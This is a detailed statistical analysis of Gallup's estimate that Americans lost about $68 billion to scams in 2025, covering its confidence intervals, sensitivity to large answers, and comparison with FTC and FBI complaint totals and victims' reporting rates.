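Multiplying 15.5 million by $5,578, the higher mean loss for all household scams, would have given about $86 billion. Gallup didn't use that mean because it includes losses of people outside the 15.5 million.

If the mean loss is $4,371 for personal victims and $5,578 for all victims, scams against other household members must have cost about $7,000 on average, possibly because people hear about a spouse's $20,000 loss but not a $40 one. The gap could also be due to chance, since Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the household mean runs from $2,487 to $10,072.

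Another estimate uses the household scams, which 10% of adults reported. Multiplying 10% of 267 million adults by $5,578 gives $149 billion, but this counts a scam twice if two adults live in the home. If every affected home had two adults, the corrected total would be about $75 billion. More than half of the scams in this calculation are also included in the $68 billion estimate, so it isn't independent evidence. But it suggests that counting only personal victims made little difference to the total.

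The median household scam cost $500, and Malek Ash reports that 56% cost $500 or less. Gallup's confidence interval for the median is $350 to $500. The upper end equals the median, probably because many people answered exactly $500. There is no published median for personal victims. If theirs was also $500, multiplying it by 15.5 million victims would give $7.8 billion, about a ninth of the $68 billion estimate.

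The most expensive quarter of household scams accounts for at least 88% of the money lost. The cheapest quarter cost no more than $125 each, the next quarter no more than $500, and the third quarter no more than $2,000. Even if every loss in these three quarters were at the top of its range, together they would account for only $656 of the mean loss of $5,578.

### Gross and net losses

The $68 billion includes money that victims later got back, and Gallup didn't publish how much that was. If the 34% of victims who recovered something got everything back, and had lost the same amount on average as the others, the net loss would be about $45 billion. It could be lower if banks refunded the largest losses.

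Whether to use gross or net losses depends on whose losses are being measured. Riek, Böhme and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, surveyed internet users in six European countries and separated victims' initial losses from their final out-of-pocket losses. They treat the difference as a loss to industry, because banks and other service providers pay the compensation. Identity theft involving financial accounts caused high initial losses, but most of those victims received substantial compensation. Scams caused the worst losses of any crime type in the survey.

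When a bank refunds a customer from its own money, the scammer still has the payment, so the gross figure is right for the country as a whole. If the bank instead recalls the payment in time, nobody loses money and the gross figure is too high. Gallup's printed questions don't distinguish between these cases.

### The published intervals

Gallup used a bootstrap to calculate the interval for the mean but doesn't say which version. The simplest version works like the earlier example with ten invented victims, except that each draw has as many answers as there were personal victims, probably about 270, and the mean is weighted. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the middle 95% of the results the percentile interval and uses 10,000 repetitions.

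Gallup's interval for the mean is $2,055 to $7,725. The upper end is $3,354 above the estimate and the lower end is $2,316 below it, a lopsidedness that comes from the large losses. Including the biggest loss three times in a draw makes the mean very high, but leaving it out lowers the mean only to around the average of the other losses.

For the national total, Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Multiplying the ends of the interval for the mean by 15.5 million gives a wider range, from $32 billion to $120 billion. The report doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with either interval. Including uncertainty about the number of victims should widen Gallup's interval by about 2%, so it can't explain why that interval is narrower. Gallup may have run a separate bootstrap for the total, with different random draws or a different method.

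### How much one answer counts

Gallup doesn't publish the number of personal victims in the sample. Roughly 10% of adults reported a scam in their household, including 5.8% who were scammed themselves, which suggests that about 270 of the 472 respondents reporting a household scam were personal victims. Each personal victim then represents about 57,000 people, so a single reported loss of $200,000 adds more than $11 billion to the national total. Removing that one answer would lower the estimate from $68 billion to $56 billion.

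The same answer has a large effect in the bootstrap because each time it appears in a draw, it raises that draw's total by $11 billion. It would be missing from 37% of the draws, appear once in 37%, twice in 18% and at least three times in 8%.

The width of the published interval suggests how large the largest reported loss was. Dividing the width by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of about $1,450. For 270 equally weighted answers, this implies a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of nearly $24,000. If nobody had lost more than $100,000 and the mean was $4,371, the standard deviation could be at most about $20,400. At least one personal victim therefore probably reported losing more than $100,000, and the same calculation gives a largest loss of about $130,000 or more. The actual weights make this less certain, because a smaller loss by someone with a high weight can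 widen the interval just as much. Gallup reported only that the more costly scams reached "tens of thousands of dollars".

### Florêncio and Herley's objection

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), criticized survey estimates of this kind in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. They examined surveys of cybercrime losses and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Their argument begins with the fact that a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of dollars. In the United States, the richest 1% and the poorest 90% of households each held about a third of the wealth. A survey of 1,000 households would therefore estimate the poorest 90%'s share from about 900 answers and the richest 1%'s share from about ten.

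The Survey of Consumer Finances, run for the US Federal Reserve, deals with this by adding a separate sample of very rich households. One edition had 3,824 ordinary households and 438 from two wealthy groups. Nobody has a list of people who lost very large sums to scammers, so a scam survey can't easily add a similar sample.

Florêncio and Herley also argue that errors in reported losses don't cancel out. Someone who lost $5,000 can understate the loss by at most $5,000, but can overstate it by any amount. They illustrate this with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female sexual partners as women report male ones, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. A few men who report very high numbers produce most of the difference, which almost disappears among the 90% of people who reported fewer than 20 partners.

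One or two answers can also greatly change a survey's estimate of total dollars. In the 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or about 10%, to estimated US household wealth. The closest parallel to Gallup's survey is the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, which found about 181 victims among 4,917 respondents. The FTC discarded two answers, one because it wasn't identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Together they would have added $37.3 billion to a total of $15.6 billion.

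Florêncio and Herley give the FTC's estimates as $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. If the FTC had kept the two answers it discarded, its 2006 estimate would have been $52.9 billion, in line with the other years. The FTC may well have been right to remove them, but removing two people's answers made identity theft losses appear to have fallen by two-thirds.

Their third point is that false reports distort estimates more when the event is rare. If 1% of people are victims and 1% habitually lie in surveys, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. This problem is less severe for Gallup because 5.8% of adults reported a scam, but people who falsely report a scam can also invent a loss. One invented loss of $50,000 would add $2.9 billion to the total.

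Florêncio and Herley suggest treating a high ratio of mean to median as a warning sign. The ratio for US wealth is about 4, and they write that anything higher would require an infeasibly large sample. The ratio for household scam losses in Gallup's survey is 11, so the survey clearly fails this test.

Some of their other complaints don't apply to Gallup's survey. They say readers should give no weight to a survey whose methods are undisclosed and can discard one that gives no measure of concentration. Gallup published its method, the mean, the median and an interval. Its sample is also about five times the size of the 1,000-person survey in their best-known example, where one $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimate.

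### Replies and refinements

*Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), a Shostack + Friends Blog post by a colleague of the two researchers, largely agreed with them and argued for only a small exception. Later work has mostly tried to improve the surveys. Herley himself helped run a larger one, of 11,953 people in the US. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022), which reports the results, describes careful surveys as necessary alongside complaint data, which are known to suffer from underreporting. A sample of that size would have made Gallup's interval about a third narrower, other things being equal. Halving the interval would take four times as many respondents as Gallup had, or about 20,000.

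*Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) also defends large victim surveys because they collect loss figures directly from victims and need fewer modelling assumptions than estimates from macroeconomic data. But even a large survey can contain a false or mistyped answer.

Riek and colleagues responded to the criticism more directly. They interviewed 6,394 internet users and deliberately included 256 additional victims, for a total of 1,242 victims. They fitted a curve to the losses so that the mean would depend less on individual answers. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve, fitted most types of crime best. Among scam victims who lost money, the ordinary mean was €1,078 and the mean from the curve was €783. A single reported loss of €30,000 had raised the ordinary mean.

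A fitted curve can also raise the estimate. For identity theft involving PayPal, which had fewer than 15 victims with losses, the mean rose from €2,039 to €4,425. The curve allowed for larger losses than anyone in that group had reported.

Gallup's published median and quartiles for household scam losses fit a lognormal distribution, in which the median is as many times the lower quartile as the upper quartile is times the median. The median loss was $500, and the quartiles were $125 and $2,000, a factor of four in each direction. A lognormal distribution with these values has a mean of about $4,100, compared with the $5,578 that Gallup calculated from the answers. If the mean for personal victims were lower by the same proportion, the national total would be about $50 billion. This is only a rough check, because people tend to report round numbers and a small change in the quartiles changes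 the mean a lot.

The choice of curve also affects how concentrated the losses appear to be. Florêncio and Herley use a Pareto distribution, in which the share of money *W* held by the top fraction *P* of people is:

**W = P^((α − 2) / (α − 1))**

The lower α is, the more concentrated the money. Gallup's ratio of 11 implies an α of about 2.05. The table compares this with the lognormal curve:

| Victims with the largest losses | Number among 270 | Share of money, lognormal | Share of money, Pareto |
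|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3 | 39% | 80% |
| Top 5% | 14 | 66% | 87% |
| Top 10% | 27 | 78% | 90% |
| Top 25% | 68 | 92% | 94% |

The Pareto curve fits the middle of the data badly. With a median of $500, it would put the upper quartile at about $970 instead of $2,000. The lognormal curve's shares are therefore more believable, although the real losses may have a heavier tail than it does. Even so, three people would account for more than a third of the $68 billion.

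### Why small samples usually miss the largest losses

Exaggerated answers push a survey's mean up, but the sampling itself tends to work in the other direction. Suppose that one scam victim in 600 loses $1.2 million and everyone else loses $2,000. The true mean is about $4,000, and 15.5 million victims would lose $62 billion. Random samples of 270 victims would give these results:

| Victims in the sample who lost $1.2 million | Share of samples | Mean loss | National estimate |
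|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | $2,000 | $31 billion |
| 1 | 29% | $6,437 | $100 billion |
| 2 or more | 8% | $10,874 or more | $169 billion or more |

Almost two-thirds of the samples give half the true total, and no sample comes close to $62 billion. The estimates average out to the true total only because a few very high ones offset the many low ones. Real losses vary more smoothly, so the pattern is less extreme, but it still exists whenever rare large losses make up much of the total.

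The bootstrap can't correct this, just as it couldn't in the example with ten victims. In the first row of the table, its interval would start and end at $2,000. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) reports the same weakness in simulations of a harder problem, estimating the probability of an event that happens about once in 100,000 tries. The bootstrap worked well with light tails, but with heavy tails its intervals missed the true value far too often in samples of fewer than 10 million. A mean is much easier to estimate than such a small probability, so these sample sizes don't apply to Gallup's survey.

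Skewness, meaning that the losses stretch much further above the middle than below it, causes trouble of its own. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) tested methods on small samples and found that the standard textbook interval did well on symmetric data, even with heavy tails, but not on skewed data. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples and gives a formula that corrects the textbook interval for skewness:

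**mean + (κ × (1 + 2t²) ± t) × standard error**

Here *t* is about 1.96 and κ measures the skewness relative to the sample size. If Gallup used the percentile method, the asymmetry of its interval implies a κ of about 0.13. With the standard error of $1,450, the formula gives a range of roughly $3,100 to $8,800 for the mean, or $48 billion to $136 billion for the total. Both ends are higher than the published ones. This correction is approximate, and Gallup may have used a version of the bootstrap that already includes part of it. The correction also assumes that every reported loss is true.

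### Trimming and capping large answers

Pollsters can limit the effect of extreme answers by trimming, which discards the largest ones, or by capping, which lowers every answer above a ceiling to that ceiling. Both make the estimate more stable, but too low if the large losses are real. If the losses followed the lognormal curve above, capping them at $50,000 would lower the mean by 27%, and discarding the top 1% would lower it by 39%. These reductions would lower Gallup's total to about $49 billion and $42 billion, respectively.

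Gallup doesn't mention trimming, capping or any other rule for implausible amounts. Unless it used one, the $68 billion includes every large answer in full. Readers would need to know any cut-off, because the choice could change the total by tens of billions of dollars.

Checking the largest answers individually is better than applying a fixed limit. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz did this in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), comparing the 1,100 largest amounts in cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie with the written description of each case. They found few errors, and 90% of those came from a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. One such mistake by a respondent who was personally scammed would add $2.8 billion to Gallup's total.

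Gallup interviewed 20 victims or members of their households in depth, but the report doesn't say whether these included the people with the largest losses. Publishing the ten largest reported losses, with their weights, would let readers judge how much the $68 billion estimate depends on them, and it wouldn't identify anyone.

### "At least $68 billion"

Gallup's report gives losses as "at least" $68 billion in one place and "roughly" or "about" $68 billion in others. The press release, Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), says "approximately".

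The true total could be below $68 billion even though the survey left out some scams, because the published interval for the scams it did cover starts at $33 billion. If those scams cost victims $33 billion, the omitted ones would have to add another $35 billion to reach $68 billion. That is unlikely, because the most-costly-scam rule always leaves out the smaller loss.

Correcting for skewness raises the lower end of the interval to about $48 billion, still $20 billion below the estimate. The true total could be well above $68 billion, because small samples tend to miss the largest losses. It could also be lower, because respondents may have exaggerated their losses or reported scams that didn't happen in 2025, and no confidence interval accounts for these errors. "Roughly $68 billion" is the better wording, provided that the interval of $33 billion to $114 billion appears next to it.

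## What the FTC and FBI totals count

The FTC's $15.9 billion for 2025 depends on who complains, to whom, and how the agency classifies what they report.

The FTC's annual report to Congress, *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), describes a case from December 2024. An older adult called a number in a fake Microsoft pop-up, and a scammer persuaded them to wire $49,500 to a fraudulent bank account. The victim quickly told the FTC, which referred the report to the recovery team at IC3, the FBI's complaint center. The team contacted the receiving bank and froze the full amount. The scam could therefore appear as a $49,500 loss in both agencies' databases, even if the victim later got all the money back.

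### What goes into Consumer Sentinel

The FTC keeps consumer reports in a database called Consumer Sentinel. People can file a report on the agency's website or by phone, and nearly 180 other sources contribute. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, names several of them, including IC3, the US Postal Inspection Service, state attorneys general and Canada's Competition Bureau. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports directly in 2025, while Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle only link to the FTC's reporting page.

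The FTC sorts the reports it receives into fraud, identity theft and other consumer problems. In 2024, it received more than 6.5 million reports, of which 2.6 million were about fraud and 1.1 million about identity theft. Only the fraud reports count towards its total for fraud losses. In 2025, it received 3 million fraud reports, with $15.9 billion in losses.

The fraud category includes online shopping problems and, as in Gallup's survey, it isn't always clear when a bad purchase counts as a scam. In the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), most people who reported a shopping scam said the goods never arrived. Others received counterfeits or something very different from what they ordered.

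Most fraud reports don't involve a loss. In 2024, about 1 million of the 2.6 million people who reported fraud (38%) said they had lost money, according to the FTC (2025). The rest had typically spotted a scam and reported the attempt. Among people aged 60 and over, 74% of fraud reports mentioned no loss.

The share of reports without a loss is even higher for imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be a bank, a government agency or another trusted party. Quartz (2026) puts it at roughly four in five of the 1 million imposter complaints in 2025. The 3 million fraud reports therefore represent fewer than 3 million victims, and comparing them with Gallup's 15 million would make underreporting look smaller than it is.

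Including no-loss reports also affects which contact methods look most common. Text messages were the most common way scammers made contact among all fraud reports for 2025, but they accounted for only 7% of reports with a loss. Websites and apps accounted for 31% of those, and social media for 28%.

### Calendar year or fiscal year

Gallup describes the $15.9 billion as a fiscal-year figure in an endnote to its report. If so, the total covers a different period from Gallup's survey, because federal fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

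The endnote is almost certainly wrong. The FTC's testimony gives $15.9 billion as the total "in 2025" and describes the database by calendar year. It uses "FY 2025" for the agency's enforcement work and, in one sentence, for the more than $2 billion lost to scams that began on social media. That sentence may have caused the confusion.

The FTC's analysis of social media scams gives nearly the same amount, $2.1 billion, for "2025", with a note that the FTC collected no reports during that year's government shutdown. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, the day after the fiscal year ended, so the note would be irrelevant if the figures covered the fiscal year. Even the one amount that the testimony labels "FY 2025" therefore appears to be a calendar-year figure.

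The shutdown lasted about six weeks, or 12% of the year. If losses normally come in evenly and nobody filed late, the 2025 total would be about $2 billion too low. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because some people will have reported afterwards and other organisations could keep collecting complaints.

The totals also change after publication. The FTC first reported 2024 losses of $12.5 billion, but by December 2025 its figure had risen to about $12.8 billion. The $15.9 billion total may also grow.

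### What goes into the FBI total

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from individuals and businesses about all kinds of internet crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and $20.877 billion in losses. The losses were 26% higher than in 2024. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can assign a crime type and an adjusted loss. The report's data notes explain the loss adjustment only for ransomware, where the figure excludes costs such as lost business and wages.

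The report's average loss of $20,699 is the total reported losses divided by all complaints, including those that reported no loss.

Much of what IC3 receives has nothing to do with scams as Gallup defined them. Its categories include stalking, threats of violence and data breaches at companies. The FBI groups 452,868 of the complaints, with losses of $17.697 billion, as "cyber-enabled fraud". Sixteen of the report's crime types add up to exactly these two totals, which shows what the group contains:

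| Crime types within cyber-enabled fraud | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $0.93 billion |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $0.80 billion |
| Non-payment or non-delivery, employment, real estate, lottery, advance fee, overpayment, charity | 109,775 | $1.52 billion |
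| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Extortion, identity theft, card and check fraud, counterfeiting | 141,964 | $0.62 billion |

In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or imitates an email account to divert a payment, often a company's wire transfer. The average loss was about $123,000. Individuals can also be victims, for example when they wire a payment to a supplier, but most of this money probably belonged to organisations, so a survey of adults would rarely capture these losses.

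The last row is also mostly outside Gallup's definition, which leaves out ordinary card fraud and identity theft. Extortion, which relies on threats, accounts for a fifth of the group's complaints but less than 1% of its losses.

The first five rows, which total about 286,000 complaints and $14.0 billion, come closest to what Gallup measured. The match is only approximate because each complaint gets a single crime type. If someone gives a password to a fake bank and the scammer then empties the account, an analyst could file the case under phishing or personal data breach, neither of which is part of cyber-enabled fraud. Personal data breaches account for another $1.3 billion, some of which may have started with a deception. The five rows also include some cases outside what Gallup measured, such as sellers who shipped goods and were never paid, which count as "non-payment", and complaints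 from other countries.

The FBI also tags complaints with descriptors, such as cryptocurrency, which had $11.4 billion in losses. Those losses are already counted under the crime types, so adding them to the figures in the table would count the same money twice.

### Why the two totals can't be added

Adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to the FBI's $20.9 billion gives $36.8 billion, but that sum counts some losses twice. IC3 contributes some of its complaints to Consumer Sentinel. The FTC also refers large losses to IC3's recovery team, as it did with almost 700 reports in 2024. Some victims complain to both agencies on their own.

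The figures for older adults give a rough idea of how much IC3 contributes. The FTC leaves IC3 data out of most of its age statistics because IC3 asks for age in different ranges. Without IC3, people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion in 2024. In a separate calculation that includes the IC3 subset, 73% of all reported losses came with an age, and people aged 60 and over accounted for 42% of those:

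**$12.75 billion × 0.73 × 0.42 = $3.9 billion**

The difference suggests that IC3 supplied at least $1.5 billion of the 2024 Sentinel total from this age group alone. Losses reported by younger people and by those who gave no age would add to that.

People reported losing at least $15.9 billion, the FTC's total, to one or both agencies. If the FTC total included nothing from IC3, adding the $14.0 billion from the table would give a combined figure of about $30 billion. The real figure must be lower because the agencies share complaints, but finding it would require matching individual complaints.

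### How concentrated the money is

A small share of victims accounts for nearly all the money in complaint data, as in Gallup's survey. For 2024, the FTC published the losses by size:

| Reported loss | Combined losses in 2024 | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 1% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6% |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 93% |

Of the people who reported a loss, only 13% lost $10,000 or more. If about 1 million people reported losing money that year, roughly 130,000 were in this group, and they lost an average of about $90,000 each. The other 87% lost an average of about $1,100.

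The pattern was similar among older adults in 2025. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) describes a newer FTC report in which 6% of older victims had lost $100,000 or more. These 6,769 people, up from 1,136 in 2020, accounted for 70% of the age group's $3 billion, or about $310,000 each. The FTC's overall total was about $3 billion in 2020, and the agency attributes much of the growth since then to losses of this size.

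Investment scams are the largest source of these losses, costing people who reported to Sentinel over $7.9 billion in 2025, about half of the total. The FTC's testimony gives an "average" loss of over $10,000, but an FTC alert reposted by Franklin Matters (2026) calls the same figure a median. It must be a median, because a mean near $10,000 would imply nearly 800,000 investment victims, more than a quarter of all the people who reported fraud. In the FBI's data, the mean loss per investment complaint was about $118,000.

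Imposter scams have a smaller typical loss but a similarly long tail. Quartz gives a median loss of $700 among people who lost money. If a fifth of the 1 million people who complained lost money, the $3.5 billion in imposter losses comes to a mean of about $17,500 each, or 25 times the median. Some victims lost more than $1 million. Many of the costliest cases begin with a fake security alert, often one that appears to come from a bank, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. The FTC (2026) notes that the only limit on these losses is often how much money the victim has available.

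A few types of scam are rare but extremely expensive. IC3 received about 725 complaints involving gold couriers, whom scammers send to collect cash or precious metals from victims. The losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. A scam this rare would most likely not appear in a sample of 5,173 adults.

Large losses make a survey estimate more unstable than a complaint total, because a survey scales them up to the whole population. But the FTC's total still depends heavily on whether people with large losses complain. If 10,000 of the people who lost $10,000 or more in 2024 had not complained, the number of fraud reports would have been 0.4% lower and the total reported losses about 7% lower.

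### What neither agency controls

Neither agency verifies every complaint. The FTC describes Sentinel data as self-reported, and people choose which details to give. Some reports are false. The winter issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), a newsletter for law enforcement agencies, mentions two criminal cases in Texas that involved false identity theft reports to the FTC. Such reports don't count towards the fraud total, and people usually have less to gain from lying about a scam than from disowning a debt.

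Duplicates are a more likely problem. The FBI says it removes duplicate losses "as much as possible", but its complaint count can still include the same person more than once. A victim who reports to the FTC, a state attorney general and IC3 could enter the Sentinel database through all three. A relative might also report the same loss. Someone else filed about 16% of the reports made directly to the FTC for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group, perhaps because families are more likely to report large losses.

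People who complain aren't a random sample of victims. Relative to their numbers, older adults filed far more no-loss reports than younger adults but fewer reports of lost money. The FTC suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report a failed scam, or both. Complaint data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the data are a poor guide to which age group scammers deceive most often.

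The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to file one. The economists Grosz and Raval found that a redesign of the FTC's reporting website substantially increased the number of reports, with the largest increase among older adults.

New data sources can have the same effect. The FTC added 70 in 2025, a large number for a database with fewer than 180 outside sources. By autumn, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025), 44 sources in 34 states were providing reports of toll scams, in which a text message demands payment for an unpaid road toll. The FTC (2026) announced that reports of government imposters had risen 40% in 2025, partly because of toll messages. Scammers may well have sent more of these messages, but the FTC had also become much better at collecting complaints about them.

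Changes like these probably affect the number of reports more than the dollar total, since a fake toll bill is usually small. The two can move differently. In 2024, the number of fraud reports barely changed, but total losses rose by 25% and the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money jumped from 27% to 38%. The average loss per person who lost money therefore fell by about 11%. Scammers may have succeeded more often that year, or more people with modest losses may have decided to complain.

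## Why the survey total is four times the FTC total

Gallup's $68 billion is 4.3 times the $15.9 billion that people reported to Consumer Sentinel for 2025. The ratio changes with the complaint total used, and with where the true figure lies in the survey's interval of $33 billion to $114 billion:

| Complaint total for 2025 | Reports | Losses | Survey total ÷ losses | Ratio at the ends of the interval |
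|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, all fraud | 3 million | $15.9 billion | 4.3 | 2.1 to 7.2 |
| FBI, all internet crime | 1.0 million | $20.9 billion | 3.3 | 1.6 to 5.5 |
| FBI, cyber-enabled fraud | 453,000 | $17.7 billion | 3.8 | 1.9 to 6.4 |
| FBI, crime types closest to Gallup's definition | 286,000 | $14.0 billion | 4.9 | 2.4 to 8.1 |

Even the low end of the survey's interval is about twice the FTC total, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap. False or exaggerated answers could explain it.

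The gap in the number of people is even wider. The survey's estimate of 15.5 million victims is five times the number of fraud reports in Sentinel, and most of those reports involve no loss. If 38% of the 2025 reports involved a loss, as in 2024, there would be about 1.1 million of them, or one for every 14 victims in the survey's estimate.

That share may not hold for 2025, since it rose sharply in 2024. Among people aged 60 and over, however, it held steady at 26%. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), about 123,000 of the 469,597 reports from this age group in 2025 included a loss.

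The survey total covers 14 times as many victims as the FTC total but only four times as much money, so it must include many small losses that people never reported to the FTC. The average loss in the 1.1 million Sentinel reports would be about $14,000, compared with $4,371 among personal victims in the survey. Gallup also asked whether victims had reported the scam, so its data can be used to test whether non-reporting is enough to explain the gap.

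### Whom the victims told

The answers cover all household scams, which means that some respondents were answering for a spouse or a parent:

| Whom the victim told | Share of household scams |
|---|---|
| A bank or other financial institution | 55% |
| A payment app | 25% |
| State or local law enforcement | 18% |
| The FTC | 10% |
| Federal law enforcement | 7% |
| The FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% |
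| At least one organisation of any kind | 79% |

The shares of scams reported to the FTC and to federal law enforcement add up to 17%, but only 13% of scams were reported to either, so victims reported about 4% to both. Roughly four in ten people who reported to the FTC also reported to federal law enforcement, which is another reason not to add the FTC and FBI totals.

Most victims reported the scam, usually to a company that might return their money. In about two-thirds of cases, they told a bank, a payment app, the local police or someone else, but no federal agency. Gallup notes that reports to banks and payment apps usually don't reach the national systems that law enforcement uses.

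Victims who told their bank were also more likely to be satisfied with the result (34%) than those who told a payment app or website (19%) or federal authorities (19%).

Gallup asked respondents why the victim had not reported the scam and let them choose several reasons. Three-quarters said the victim didn't think reporting would help get the money back, 64% said the victim didn't think it would help stop future scams, and 58% said the victim was unsure where to report the scam. A man in his twenties who had lost money to a fake seller on social media told Gallup he would have had to look up where to report it. A woman recruited by scammers as a secret shopper was afraid of facing criminal charges herself.

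The pessimism about getting money back is mostly justified in the FTC's case. In 2024, the agency passed almost 700 reports to the FBI's recovery team, fewer than one in a thousand of the reports with a loss. Its enforcement cases returned more than $311 million to consumers in fiscal year 2025, about 2% of what people reported losing to fraud in 2025. The belief that reports do nothing to stop scammers is less justified. More than 2,000 US law enforcers can search the database, and many of the agency's own fraud cases begin with it or draw on it, according to the FTC's testimony.

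These reasons may not explain much of the gap, because they seem to come only from households where the victim told nobody, which would be about 100 respondents. The larger group, who called only their bank, may have had different reasons, such as thinking the bank would pass the report on. Gallup asked the whole sample a more useful question, and 65% of adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 scam.

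### More reports than the agencies received

If 10% of the 15.5 million victims told the FTC, the agency should have received about 1.55 million reports of scams with a loss. Sentinel holds about 1.1 million, and some of those came from other organisations. The survey therefore implies at least a third more reports than the FTC received.

Sampling error could explain the gap between the expected number of reports and the Sentinel figure. The 10% is based on roughly 47 respondents and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Combined with the uncertainty in the number of victims, this puts the expected number of reports between 1.0 and 2.1 million. The Sentinel figure is near the bottom of that range.

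The same check shows a much larger mismatch for federal law enforcement. A reporting rate of 7% implies 1.1 million reports, but IC3 received only about 286,000 complaints in the crime types closest to Gallup's definition. That would be a rate of 1.8%, or 2.9% if all 453,000 complaints about cyber-enabled fraud are counted. The margin of error on the 7% is less than 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Some victims may have reported to the Postal Inspection Service or a local FBI office instead of IC3, but most probably didn't.

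One explanation is that the survey overcounted victims because respondents included older scams or bad purchases. The survey would match the FTC's reports if the number of victims were about 11 million, and the earlier correction for telescoping lowered the estimate to as little as 12.6 million. But matching the FBI's complaints would require a drop to about 4 million, and an error that large is hard to believe.

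More likely, respondents overstated how often victims reported scams. Some may have said yes because reporting a crime sounds responsible, or because they assumed the local police or the bank had informed the FBI. Respondents answering for a relative may have guessed.

Some reports to the FTC also never enter its fraud count. In 44% of household scams, the victim gave the scammer account details or personal identification. Some of these victims could have filed identity theft reports instead of fraud reports. The FTC received nearly 1.4 million identity theft reports in 2025, according to Rijo. Other victims may have tried to report during the government shutdown and not tried again.

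### A fifth of the dollars

Victims reported expensive scams more often. Gallup found that they reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those costing $2,000 or more.

These bands roughly match the cheapest quarter, the middle half and the most expensive quarter of household scams. Because the most expensive quarter accounts for at least 88% of the money, its reporting rate largely determines how many dollars the agencies hear about. If nearly all the money were in that band, the expected amount would be:

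**0.20 × $68 billion = $13.6 billion**

Applying the 11% rate to the remaining 12% of the money lowers this to $12.9 billion. Either figure is close to the FTC's $15.9 billion. To match it exactly, reports to Sentinel would have had to cover 23% of the dollars lost. That is plausible, since the top band includes losses of both $2,000 and $200,000, and victims of the larger ones probably report more often.

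The reporting rates that victims gave are therefore enough to explain why the survey total is four times the FTC total. But other totals could be explained in the same way:

| If the true total was | Share of the money that reached Sentinel |
|---|---|
| $33 billion | 48% |
| $68 billion | 23% |
| $114 billion | 14% |

The survey can't measure the reporting rate for large losses precisely enough to rule out the first or last row. Only 59 of the 472 respondents said that the victim had told the FTC or federal law enforcement, and Gallup advises caution with results for this group. In the top band, probably about 24 of 118 respondents said this. The margin of error on that 20% is about 8 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Dividing $15.9 billion by 28% gives a total of about $57 billion, and dividing it by 12% gives more than $130 billion.

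The total would be $33 billion only if about half of the money lost had been reported. For that to happen, the people who lost the most would have to report far more often than the top band as a whole, and they may well do so. The FTC wrote in its October 2026 report to Congress that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

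This check would also change if respondents overstated how often they reported scams. If the true reporting rate in the top band were 15% instead of 20%, only about $10 billion of the $68 billion would have reached the agencies, and the FTC's total would be more than 50% higher than expected. That would mean either that the survey missed a lot of money or that the victims with the largest losses reported unusually often.

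### Eleven people with large losses

The calculation can also start from the complaints. In the FTC's 2024 data, about 128,000 people reported losing $10,000 or more, with an average loss of $92,000. If they were 20% of all victims who lost at least $10,000, there would be about 640,000 such victims, with combined losses of $59 billion.

This group would make up about 11 of the roughly 270 personal victims in Gallup's survey. Other reporting rates give very different results:

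| Reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Victims with such losses | Their combined losses | Expected number among 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | $118 billion | 22 |
| 20% | 640,000 | $59 billion | 11 |
| 40% | 320,000 | $30 billion | 6 |

A sample expected to include 11 such people could easily include as few as 5 or as many as 18. Each $92,000 loss would add about $5.3 billion to the national total, so the group would contribute between $26 billion and $95 billion, depending only on who was sampled. That range is nearly as wide as the interval Gallup published.

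As a rough comparison, the lognormal curve that fits the quartiles of household losses puts about 7% of losses above $10,000, with an average of about $41,000. That would be 20 of the survey's 270 victims. Scaled up to 15 million victims nationally, these large losses would total about $46 billion. The curve therefore implies more people with large losses than the FTC data do at a 20% reporting rate, but a smaller average loss among them. With so few respondents involved, the two results are reasonably close.

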